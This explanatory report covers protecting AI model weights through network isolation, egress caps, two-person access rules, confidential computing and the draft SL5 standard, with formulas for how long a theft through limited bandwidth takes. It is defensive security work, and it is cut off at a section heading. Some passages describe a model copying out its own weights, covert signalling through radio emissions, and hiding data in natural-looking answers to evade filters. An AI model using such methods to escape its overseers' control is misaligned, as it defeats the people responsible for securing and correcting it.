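# Network isolation and access restrictions as protection for AI model weights

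## Model weights, the people who would steal them, and what isolation means

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's code and enough computing power can run the model, and the weights are stored in files that can be copied like any others. A company that wants to keep a model to itself therefore has to decide which machines may connect to the ones holding those files, how much data may leave, and which of its staff may have access. Network isolation covers the connections between machines, while access restrictions, as the term is used here, cover the people.

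### What a thief gets

RAND, an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that AI companies should protect weights ahead of most of their other assets, because weights hold the result of all the expensive work. The report cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its network, which it may be possible to work out from the weights. The thief can then run the model without filters or monitoring, or train it further for other purposes.

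The size of the file depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the owner uses to store each one. A model with 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes. Developers often round the parameters to save memory, so the same trillion parameters may take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits or 500 gigabytes at 4. Many leading companies don't publish parameter counts, but RAND assumed in 2024 that the most capable models already took up terabytes and would keep growing.

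The large size of model weights helps the defender. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare weights with the research ideas behind them, which are held in code, documents and people's heads and can leak in a short conversation. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and no engineer can memorise 2 terabytes. Limiting the flow of bytes can therefore do much to protect weights but very little to protect ideas. The amount of data a thief would need to move is open to dispute, however. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) argue that a thief could shrink the file at least 16-fold, because a thief, unlike the owner, can accept a slow and costly repair of the model afterwards.

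Nobody can take back a stolen copy of a model's weights. The original stays where it was, so the owner may not notice the theft, and further copies cost the thief almost nothing. In discussing openly released weights, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, notes that the French company Mistral published its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it. NTIA also notes that developers can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Stolen weights can be shared and used in the same ways. A company can close a customer's account, but it has no similar control over a file on someone else's disk. By RAND's count, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly by 2024.

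### Who the attackers are

RAND sorts attacks into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. Each has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which describes a system able to withstand attacks of that capacity.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by better hackers | SL1: can likely thwart these attempts |
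| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most of them |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer means and real access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart them |
| OC4 | 100 people of varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations |
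| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of them |

The promised protection gets weaker towards the bottom of the table. RAND attaches no probabilities to "likely" or "plausibly", and it says the top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations every year, so a system that stops most of them may still lose its weights to one. In 2024, RAND judged that no one could yet reach SL5 and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

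These are expert judgments from interviews with about thirty specialists. They largely agreed about the weaker attackers and about what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about state attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

RAND puts insiders (people with legitimate access who steal, or help others to steal) in the same class as criminal gangs, OC3, because robust defence against either takes a similar investment. The measures only partly overlap, though, and the difference matters a lot for network isolation. A gang on another continent has to take the weights out over a network, whereas an employee in the data centre may be able to carry them out on a drive. The classes also mix in practice, since a state may well use an insider. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion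 and getting an agent hired.

### Forms of isolation

Network traffic can come in (ingress), go out (egress) or move between machines inside the same organisation. The common forms of isolation, listed below roughly from loosest to strictest, differ mainly in which of these they control.

An access list is a set of rules on a router or firewall that allows or blocks connections based on their source and destination. It can filter connections in either direction, though companies mostly use it to control incoming ones. It does little against an attacker who has taken over a machine the list allows.

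Segmentation divides an internal network into zones and checks traffic at their borders. It mainly restricts movement within the network, so someone who breaks into an office laptop has to break through again to reach the servers that hold the weights. A weight enclave is a strict form of segmentation in which a separately isolated zone contains only the weights and the machines that must read them.

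Deny-by-default egress blocks every outbound connection that nobody has explicitly approved, so an intruder cannot send the weights to a server of their choosing. The approved connections stay open, however, and a thief may be able to hide data in them.

An egress limit caps how much data may leave in a given time, whatever the destination. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attack can have taken more than 10 gigabytes, so the defender need not guess the thief's method. This guarantee covers only traffic that passes through the limiter, though, so someone could still carry data out on a drive. The specialists whom RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and said they would barely trouble legitimate users, while others called them ineffective and severely harmful to normal use.

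A one-way link, often called a data diode, is hardware that can carry data in only one direction. To protect weights, the link must point inward, so that an operator can bring in training data or software updates while nothing leaves by that route. An outward link lets monitoring records out and keeps commands from coming in, which guards against sabotage but leaves an exit for the weights. An operator can't sell the model's answers over an inward link, because the answers would have to travel outward.

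An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks, so it stops network traffic in both directions. People still have to move data across it, usually on physical media, and RAND lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the known methods of attack. The term can also be used broadly, as in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), where an air-gapped network may connect several distant buildings through encrypted links.

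The order is only approximate. A tight cap with no list of approved destinations may protect a 2-terabyte file better than a deny-by-default rule with one fast approved connection, and operators can combine the two. Strictness is limited mainly by commercial use. Customers reach most leading models over the internet at all hours, so at least one copy of the weights has to sit on a machine that sends answers to the outside world. RAND's benchmarks accordingly call for hardware-enforced limits on output at SL4 and a completely isolated network at SL5, with an exception for weights in production use.

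### Rules for networks and rules for people

Other restrictions apply to people. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, recommends giving access to weights by role and privilege, so that only staff whose job requires it can interact with them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, requires two people to authorise access to its weights. Compartmentation goes further by giving each person access only to the projects they need. Restrictions on people also include background checks and staff monitoring.

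Network rules apply to connections and access restrictions apply to people, so they fail in different ways. An egress limit can slow an employee who tries to upload the weights but not one who walks out with a disk. A two-person rule can stop that second employee but not an intruder who exploits a software flaw to get around the permission system. The protections overlap somewhat, because an attacker with a stolen password looks like the employee who owns it, and removing a person from the access list leaves one fewer password worth stealing.

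RAND's specialists also disagreed about how far to cut that list. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens. Others thought so deep a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggests easing this conflict by letting researchers work through software that runs the model for them and offers no easy way to copy the weights. Many more people can then use a model than could take its weights.

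### Three aims that share the same tools

People who call for a model to be "isolated" may have different purposes in mind. One is to keep thieves from reaching the weights, which mostly means controlling inbound traffic, traffic between machines inside the network, and who holds credentials. Another is to keep the weights from leaving once a thief has got in, which means controlling outbound traffic. Brown and colleagues address this second problem. They assume the attacker has already taken over the server and can read the unencrypted weights, so the only remaining problem is getting them out over a monitored connection.

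The remaining purpose is to keep a model under test from acting on the internet, for instance by attacking a real website during a hacking exercise. Testers protect the outside world with familiar tools, such as deny-by-default egress around the machine where the model's commands run. That machine often holds no weights, because it only exchanges text with a model running elsewhere. A leak from it is therefore weak evidence that a thief could get the weights, and sealing it perfectly does not protect the copy that serves customers.

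Only the first two aims protect weights against theft by outsiders. The third concerns theft only when the model itself tries to copy its weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct form of insider threat and expect defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states.

### What counts as protection

No measure keeps weights safe from everyone. Isolation still gives meaningful protection if it makes a theft impossible, slows it enough for defenders to detect it before it finishes, or makes it more expensive than another way to reach the same goal.

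Theft of model weights can only be called impossible for a particular attacker using a particular route. A server with no outside connection prevents an ordinary upload over the internet, but a bribed technician could still steal the weights.

Egress limits are meant to slow the theft of weights. Anthropic says it wants its limits to become low enough that a thief who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. It described its controls as preliminary and aimed its wider security programme primarily at sophisticated non-state attackers.

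Brown and colleagues offer a simple way to estimate whether a thief can finish before being detected. If the defender has the same chance *p* of noticing the theft each day, and the theft takes *T* days, the thief finishes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who could use the whole allowance would need 200 days to steal a 2-terabyte model. At a 1% daily chance of detection, the thief would succeed about 13% of the time. If the file were 16 times smaller, the theft would take 12.5 days and succeed about 88% of the time. If the file stayed the same size but the daily chance of detection fell to 0.1%, the thief would succeed about 82% of the time.

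So a cap is only as useful as the monitoring behind it. Assuming a constant daily chance of detection can also overstate or understate the risk to the thief, because a thief who takes more of the allowance each day is more likely to be noticed. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years, so a delay of 200 days may not be enough to catch them.

Cost is the hardest of the three to judge, because it depends on the alternatives. A thief who finds the network too slow might recruit an employee, steal the research ideas and train a similar model, or use distillation, which copies a model's abilities without its weights by training another model on its answers. If bribery costs less than defeating the egress limit, the limit is already strict enough, and tightening it adds little until the company also makes bribery harder. RAND likewise argues that, across its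 whole list of attack methods, money spent defending against one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. The effect of an added cost also depends on the attacker's budget. An extra $5 million would put a theft beyond the means of an OC3 gang, but it is 0.5% of what RAND allows for an OC5 operation.

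## How isolation is designed: standards and companies' own accounts

For each of its security levels, RAND lists the minimum measures a company would need. The isolation measures reduce the number of copies of the weights, limit what people can do with each copy and, at the highest levels, disconnect the machines that hold the weights.

### Fewer copies and narrower interfaces

A company at SL2 keeps its weights on servers and never on laptops. At SL3 it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, perhaps one copy for training, one for research and one for customers, on machines that aren't also used for less secure work. Making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND treats this centralisation as a precondition for many other controls, because guarding one server well doesn't help if a thief can take a forgotten copy from a badly guarded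 one. Some companies may not have centralised their weights yet. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this would probably become rarer.

At SL3 and above, even authorised users work with the weights only through a restricted interface, and RAND offers several designs for different kinds of work.

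The narrowest option gives users a short list of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Customers can send and receive text. Researchers who fine-tune the model (train it further for some purpose) can also pass numbers through it forwards and backwards without seeing the weights. Certification takes care because a function that looks harmless can leak a lot if someone calls it often enough. For example, a function that returns one weight at a time will eventually return them all.

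Researchers who need to run their own code can do so on a server that accepts unlimited data but restricts output to a low rate, such as 400 kilobytes an hour. RAND suggests keeping the yearly total below 1% of the size of the weights. It also advises setting the limit as though the file were at least ten times smaller, since a thief might settle for a rounded or partial copy. These figures are illustrative and not all consistent. RAND also mentions a possible quota of 1 gigabyte a month per person, but one researcher who used all of it would take out 12 gigabytes a year, more than 1% of a 1-terabyte model.

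Engineers have the most freedom in a room with no network connection, where they can do whatever they like with the weights. Protection then depends on keeping storage devices from entering or leaving, and on the designers' assumption that nobody can take much out on paper or in their head. This design costs more than the others and is harder to extend to many people.

RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code behind an output limit, 50 use the disconnected room, and 20 copy the weights. Researchers would have to change how they work, because popular tools for debugging and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) give users full access to the weights.

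### Limits in hardware

Software can enforce many of these rules up to SL3. Against state attackers, RAND doesn't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and recommends using dedicated devices to enforce the limits there.

| Level | Where the weights sit | Example of an output limit | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | A few centrally managed places | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for people running their own code | 2 |
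| SL4 | Physically separate machines with a few managed connections | 5% of the weights' size a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | 4 |
| SL5 | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices | For the isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month by any route, including disks and paper | 8 |

An independent layer should hold even if all the others have failed. A cable that can't carry more data could be enough to enforce the SL4 output limit. Requests to the weights also pass through purpose-built hardware that can't run arbitrary code. Any change to the interface's software waits at least 24 hours so that several people have a chance to see and block it. RAND suspected that no standard cloud service could meet the SL4 requirements.

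An SL5 system has to meet all the SL4 rules, even though the SL5 limit looks looser than the SL4 one. The SL5 limit is 5% of the model's size a year, or about 8 gigabytes a month for a 2-terabyte model, and it covers everything that leaves the isolated network. Several people must review each extraction, and extractions should be rare.

Isolation of this kind suits training and research. For the copies that serve customers, RAND proposes a sealed device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that companies use to guard cryptographic keys. The device would hold the weights and run the model but would have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no working version in 2024 and left many design questions open, including how such devices would share work during training.

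This gap was one reason SL5 could not be achieved at the time. RAND warned that some of the necessary work might take years, and advised companies that need a high security level quickly to start that work while still finishing the lower levels.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, took up those slow parts. It wants AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues therefore limited version 0.1 of the standard, published in March 2026, to measures that need long preparation, such as those for buildings and chips. They wrote it as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. In the acknowledgments, they name security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and note that these people don't necessarily endorse all of the contents.

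The design assumes that a company's most valuable use of its best model is to have it do AI research internally. This assumption avoids the problem that RAND's sealed device was meant to solve. The public can't reach any part of the protected network, so a company couldn't use that network to sell a protected model's answers over the internet. Companies that earn their money that way would need a separate design for the copies their customers use.

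Each weight enclave within the air-gapped network is in a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. The wider network can span several cities and includes the researchers' terminals, less sensitive models and the machines for ordinary experiments. The entire network is in "red zones", shielded areas built to rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities.

Following one request helps show what each barrier is for. Suppose a researcher in San Francisco wants to know how switching off one part of a protected model changes its answers to 1,000 questions. The weights are in a data centre in another state.

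The draft rules ban wireless devices, cameras and microphones from red zones, so a researcher must leave her phone outside. She enters through a pair of interlocking doors, which keep a stranger from following her in. Her terminal has no route to the internet, so a hacker abroad can't reach it directly or send a malicious email to it. At least two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people with the highest of the draft's five clearance levels may be in a red zone without an escort, so many researchers would need either that clearance or a constant escort.

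If her questions come from outside, they wait in a separate staging area while software checks them for content designed to manipulate or sabotage the model. Human reviewers then check what the software has flagged. This barrier is meant to stop attacks carried in the data, which an air gap can't stop because a company still has to bring data in. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, who are the attackers the standard is meant to address.

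The researcher can develop her code on the wider network, using a less sensitive model. Before she can run it on the protected model, it must be tested and cryptographically signed. The enclave blocks all unsigned code, and nobody may open an interactive coding session there. An intruder who has taken over her account therefore can't just write a program that copies the weights and run it. The signing requirement gives less protection against harmful code that looks innocent to its testers.

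The signed code travels to the data centre through two encryption devices in series at each end of the link. The devices come from different manufacturers, following a practice that the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the "Rule of Two". Someone who taps the cable gets only encrypted data, and can't read it by exploiting a flaw in just one manufacturer's product. The drafters are still unsure whether any long-distance link can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices. They also haven't decided how to provide backups for devices that cut the connection when they fail.

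The code enters the enclave through a managed interface. The accelerators (the chips that run the model) check the signature again and decrypt the weights only internally. Their racks weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, to protect against spies who reconstruct data from stray signals. Thiergart and colleagues add that an advanced model might one day use such signals to communicate covertly.

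The results then have to leave through hardware that caps the outbound flow of data. A thousand short answers might come to a few megabytes, which should pass easily. A full record of the model's internal activity could be far larger, so her code would have to analyse it inside the enclave and send out a summary. The cap is there in case every earlier barrier has failed and nobody has noticed the intruder.

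Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a glimpse of what reaches her screen can still give away some research ideas. A rival could also use a large collection of the model's answers for distillation.

### Carrying disks, and what the draft leaves open

The draft requires encrypted physical media for transfers too large for the cap, such as moving a whole model to another site. These transfers bypass the cap, so their security depends on the encryption, the people who hold the keys and the people who carry the media. Two people must authorise operations on weights, and at least one must be a custodian with the highest clearance.

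The rule also makes it hard to train one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange large updates. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that each site could train separately and swap updates on disks once a day. They acknowledge that training across sites may be infeasible under the rule, and ask for evidence on whether network links could be made safe enough to relax the rule.

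The cap does not yet have a number. Each organisation would calculate its own from the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. That may not hold in the intended use, where many copies of a model doing research around the clock could produce a great deal of text. The drafters suggest deleting the model's working notes before its answers leave, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model on the wider network carry it out.

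The drafters also leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. For now, the company's chief security officer or a site manager certifies that a facility meets the rules, and the drafters ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A company under commercial pressure could choose a generous cap and approve it itself.

### What confidential computing adds

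Network barriers can't keep weights secret from someone who already controls the server that runs the model. An ordinary server decrypts the weights into memory to use them, and anyone with full control of the server can read that memory. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it from the server's operator. The weights arrive encrypted, the chip decrypts them in a protected area, and only the model's answers come out. Before receiving the weights, the chip can also prove cryptographically that it is genuine and runs approved firmware, a process called attestation.

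Companies can use chips with confidential computing for many purposes, so buying them isn't enough to protect model weights. RAND wants the chip's protected area to generate the encryption key itself, never release it, and run only audited, signed code that can output nothing but the model's response. It also wants the hardware to withstand physical attacks. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though they disagreed much more about other advanced measures. RAND nevertheless judged that the technology wasn't ready for production in mid-2024.

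Almost two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found current chips inadequate. The draft standard calls for accelerators that enforce their own isolation, so that even someone with full privileges on the server can't override it. On NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checking instead depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are meant to resist, which is a large gap for a data centre that expects spies among its technicians.

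Current products also can't prevent what the drafters call composition attacks, in which someone arranges permitted operations in an order that leaks data. Each operation may carry a valid signature, so checking signatures one at a time doesn't help. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's firmware checks the order of tasks and the main processor doesn't need to be trusted. Alternatively, a company could combine small operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks don't leak data, alone or together. It could do this without the chip maker's help, but its software might become more complicated.

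Other features have to come from the chip manufacturers. A company must ask for them before the manufacturer finishes a chip's design, and the work takes years. The drafters don't know whether accelerators that meet all their requirements will be available in time.

Even if they are, an outbound cap will remain useful because it would limit the damage if the chip's protection failed. The chip would protect the weights from someone who bypassed the network by stealing the hardware.

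### What companies say they do

Leading AI companies have emphasised different parts of these designs. Anthropic announced its controls on outbound bandwidth in May 2025, alongside its two-person rule for access to weights. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted deny-by-default egress and kept proprietary technology on offline computers. OpenAI tightened its security again between July and October 2026. Google DeepMind described a narrow interface to weights in April 2025, an approach close to RAND's short list of certified functions.

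A narrow interface is meant to keep an intruder from getting the complete weight file. Controls on outbound traffic matter if the intruder gets the file anyway and tries to upload it. The measures would work better together, and a company may well use more of them than it has announced.

Anthropic's two-person rule is the most direct of the announced measures against an employee copying the weights to a disk, provided that the two people don't collude and nobody can reach the machine by bypassing the rule. An ordinary network attack can't reach OpenAI's offline computers, but OpenAI still has to trust the people who work on them.

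Design documents and company statements describe intended controls but don't show how well they work. Deny-by-default egress could allow five approved destinations or five thousand. A bandwidth limit could make a theft take a year or an afternoon, and a narrow interface can widen as researchers ask for exceptions. Press reports about a company's controls are even weaker evidence, because the company hasn't committed itself to the details. Companies also don't publicly state which security level they have reached, as the speaker in *Security* remarked.

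Testing could close some of this gap. At SL4, RAND wants a company to place software among the weights that continually tries to copy itself out and contact a server on the internet, and to have a human team start from the machine that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out. The draft SL5 standard also calls for tests of whether data can escape, but lets each organisation decide how often to run them. Publishing the results of such tests would reveal much more about a company's isolation than publishing another list of controls.

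### Whether cloud companies' staff are covered

Anthropic runs its models partly in data centres owned by cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, whose staff can physically reach the machines. In its security standard, Anthropic promises to protect against threats including corporate espionage, and critics have argued that this must include spies who work for the cloud companies. They conclude that Anthropic is probably not meeting this commitment, because the weights can be no safer than the data centre's owner makes them.

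Anthropic has replied that it applies the same protections wherever its models run, including in the cloud. Its standard also excludes "sophisticated" insiders. That exclusion may apply to a cloud technician with privileged access, but a critic can answer that another company's employee is an outsider to Anthropic, so the promise about corporate espionage should apply.

Whether Anthropic is keeping its commitment therefore depends partly on how one reads the standard. The critics have a stronger case that the weights aren't safe from a cloud technician. Anthropic can extend its rules to a rented data centre, but vendors of commercial confidential computing don't claim it withstands physical attacks, and a cap on outbound data can't stop someone from removing a part. The protection therefore depends heavily on how closely the cloud company supervises its staff.

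RAND's benchmarks suggest what adequate supervision would involve. At SL3, the machines that hold weights serve no other organisation, and anyone coming from a public area must pass at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints. SL4 adds a separate room for the AI company's hardware, bans phones and laptops near it, and requires guarding that prevents any two people from getting in without further approval. A cloud company could provide all of this under a special contract. Evidence that it had done so would do more to resolve the dispute than a closer reading of Anthropic's standard.

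### Whether a private company can hold out against a state

Some people doubt that any company could protect a file it uses every day from a state that badly wants it. They also distrust the idea of security levels. A company can enforce its written policy perfectly and still lose the weights by a route that no one considered when writing it.

According to RAND, software monitoring and a few extra layers of defence may stop an attacker who knows two unpublished software flaws, but an attacker who knows fifty may be able to get past each layer in turn. States also reuse their tools across many operations, so one more attack costs them much less than the price of developing those tools would suggest. In 2024, RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not feasibly defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

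Supporters of SL5 can reply that the system they propose is isolated from the internet and differs from standard practice. An air gap removes the easiest routes in, and a hardware cap still works when an attacker has defeated all of the software. Supporters also don't promise certainty, as the cautious definition of SL5 shows. A company might consider it well worth paying for an 80 or 90% chance that a state's best effort would fail over two years, but a sceptic could fairly point out that one successful attack is enough to lose the weights for good.

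The two sides disagree less about what a company can do alone. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances and say that companies may need state help to make it adequate. Some of the best encryption equipment is NSA-certified and available only to the government and its contractors. Nevo, who led the work on RAND's report and is the person most closely associated with the security levels, doesn't expect companies to reach Security Level 5 unaided. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

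Government help can't protect a company from the government that provides it. RAND assumed in most of its analysis that the thief would be a foreign state working in secret. But it warned that weights would be significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations at home.

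## Calculations of how long a theft takes through a limited connection

The draft SL5 standard leaves each company to calculate its own cap on outbound data. The right cap depends on the size of the model, how much data legitimate users need, and how much of the connection a thief could use unnoticed.

### Why size helps the defender

A thief can hide stolen emails and source code in the traffic that leaves a large organisation every day, because they are small by comparison. Model weights can be larger than everything the machines holding them need to send out in months. A cap on outgoing data gives little protection to files that are small relative to this normal traffic. For example, some teams run a freely available model with a private add-on, called a LoRA, that takes up only 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg (2026), in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, estimates that about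 20 AI safety researchers using models and coding agents receive 0.7 gigabytes a day. A thief using all of that capacity could copy the add-on in about 20 minutes to 7 hours.

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2024) argues for using the large size of a model's weights to prevent their theft. In the most ambitious version, the total data the servers send out over the model's working life is smaller than its weights. A thief who took over every server and used the entire allowance would still have an incomplete copy, so the defender wouldn't need to detect anything.

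To show that this might be possible, Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people. If compression reduced each token to 0.1 bits, the books would total 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. He gave the proposal a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to resort to physical theft, and a 60% chance of being useful without such a strong guarantee. He also wrote that he wasn't a security expert and that the ideas weren't especially original.

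He later found the proposal somewhat less compelling, because developers had started making smaller models and using them more heavily. Models are much smaller than in his example. According to a reader's comment on Rinberg's post, Elon Musk has put Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion parameters, which would be 1.5 to 3 terabytes. A busy public service can send out that much text in days, so for such services what matters is how long a theft would take.

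### A formula for the time

Brown and colleagues calculate the number of days, *T*, as

*T* = *M* · *c* / (*E* · *N* · *s*)

where

- *M* is the size of the model in bits;
- *c* is the fraction of that size left after the thief compresses the weights (1 means no compression);
- *E* is the number of bits the service sends to each user per day;
- *N* is the number of accounts the thief uses each day;
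- *s* is the share of the output in which the thief can hide data.

The fraction divides the amount of data the thief has to move by the amount the thief can hide in a day's answers. If the daily chance of detection is *p*, the probability that the thief finishes unnoticed is again (1 − *p*)^*T*.

Brown and colleagues use the example of a model like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, so *M* is 2.88 × 10^13 bits, or 3.6 terabytes. The service has 100 million daily users, and the thief runs 200,000 of the accounts (0.2%), which they take to be about the most that could escape suspicion. They set *s* at 0.1 because earlier research hid up to 5 bits in a word, and an average word takes about 40 bits to store. They set *p* at 0.001, or 0.1% a day.

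Suppose each user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. The thief can then hide 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 × 10^9 bits a day, about 600 megabytes. At that rate the theft takes 6,000 days (more than 16 years) and succeeds about 0.25% of the time. If the thief can shrink the weights to 1/32 of their size, which Brown and colleagues call extreme compression, the theft takes about 188 days and succeeds about 83% of the time.

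The same formula gives much shorter times for services that send pictures, sound or video.

| What an average user receives each day | Bits per user | Time without compression | Chance of success | Time at 1/32 of the size | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 240,000 | 6,000 days | 0.25% | 188 days | 83% |
| The same plus one image | 12.24 million | 118 days | 89% | 3.7 days | 99.6% |
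| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 243 million | 5.9 days | 99.4% | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 9.24 billion | 3.7 hours | Over 99.9% | 7 minutes | Over 99.9% |

One picture a day speeds up the theft 51-fold, which is more than the thief gains from even the extreme compression. A company can avoid much of this speedup by keeping the language model on separate machines from the software that makes pictures and speech. Brown and colleagues suggest limiting the flow between the two, so that the machines with the language model's weights send out only text. The image generator would still have a fast connection, but its weights may be less valuable to a thief.

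### How much depends on the assumptions

All of these percentages apply to a thief who already controls the server. If only one attempt in ten gets that far, the 83% becomes about 8% per attempt. A company therefore can't decide from these figures whether to spend more on a cap or on keeping intruders out.

The assumed chance of detection matters about as much as compression. If *p* were 1% a day instead of 0.1%, the 188-day theft would succeed 15% of the time. If it were 0.01%, even the 6,000-day theft would succeed 55% of the time. Brown and colleagues call *p* highly situational, and no public data show which of these figures is closest for any AI company.

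They also acknowledge that they keep *p* the same however active the thief is. If the daily risk instead rises in proportion to the number of accounts, using a tenth as many accounts makes the theft take ten times as long at a tenth of the daily risk, and the chance of success stays at about 83%. Slowing the thief down then helps the defender little, unless the theft takes so long that the model is out of date by the end. A cap helps most when much of the risk comes simply from being inside the system. For example, each extra day gives someone another chance to stumble on the intruder's software.

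A cap can also improve detection. Anthropic reports that it had to work out how data flows out of its internal systems to put in its bandwidth controls, and that this helped its detection and response more generally.

The figure of 200,000 unnoticed accounts could be too high or too low. A company that checks its customers' identities might limit a thief to 2,000 accounts, which would make every time in the table 100 times longer. But Brown and colleagues assume that each account receives only the average of ten pages a day, and a business customer may receive far more. If each account received 100 pages a day, the 188 days would fall to 19.

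The formula leaves out physical theft, and Greenblatt accepted that upload limits can't prevent it. He regarded forcing thieves to physically take the weights from the building as a big win. He described a data centre with thick walls, a single entrance and searches of everyone who leaves.

### The cap that makes a theft take a year

A defender can also choose how long a theft should take and calculate the bandwidth cap needed. One terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits and a year is about 31.5 million seconds, so copying 1 terabyte takes a year at about 250 kilobits a second, or 2.7 gigabytes a day. If the thief can compress the weights sixteenfold, the cap has to fall to about 16 kilobits a second, or 170 megabytes a day, for the theft to still take a year.

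These caps are calculated for a thief who uses the full allowance, and they have to cover the combined traffic through all exits. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an intruder who takes over 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server had its own allowance of 2.7 gigabytes a day, the intruder could steal a 1-terabyte model in under an hour.

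Enforcing a low cap is fairly simple compared with most security measures. Greenblatt suggests a slow cable, as well as several independent meters on the same fibre, ideally from different manufacturers. The meters have to account for data hidden in the timing of messages, which counting bytes alone would miss.

A company could also cap only the traffic that looks suspicious. Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, proposed using a language model to flag outgoing text that the model predicts unusually poorly. If the company let through 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, stealing 2 terabytes of weights that way would take 20,000 days, so the company could accept many false alarms. However, a skilled thief can evade the filter by hiding data in text that reads naturally.

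### What a public service sends

For comparison, Rinberg estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 terabyte of text a day. The estimate starts from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many models and reported about 7 trillion tokens a week in November 2025, or 1 trillion a day. Rinberg counts 2 bytes per token, assumes that half the tokens are output, and guesses that OpenAI produces four times as much as OpenRouter.

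A trillion tokens at 2 bytes each come to 2 terabytes, not the 500 gigabytes that Rinberg gives, so the corrected total is 4 terabytes a day. But output probably makes up less than half of the tokens, because models process many more tokens than they generate. The reader who commented on Rinberg's post thought 10% more plausible, which brings the total back down to 0.8 terabytes a day.

Other estimates are similar. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or 600 gigabytes of plain text. The same reader estimated OpenAI's traffic from developers at 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If a tenth of those tokens were output, the output came to 1.7 terabytes a day. The reader's estimate for Google was about 7 terabytes a day in July 2025, perhaps spread over ten data centres. One terabyte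 a day therefore seems the right order of magnitude for 2025, though it is probably too low for the largest services now.

A terabyte a day averages 93 megabits a second, about 370 times the cap that makes a theft take a year and nearly 6,000 times the stricter cap. A thief who could use all of that traffic could steal a 1-terabyte model in a day.

### Compressing the answers

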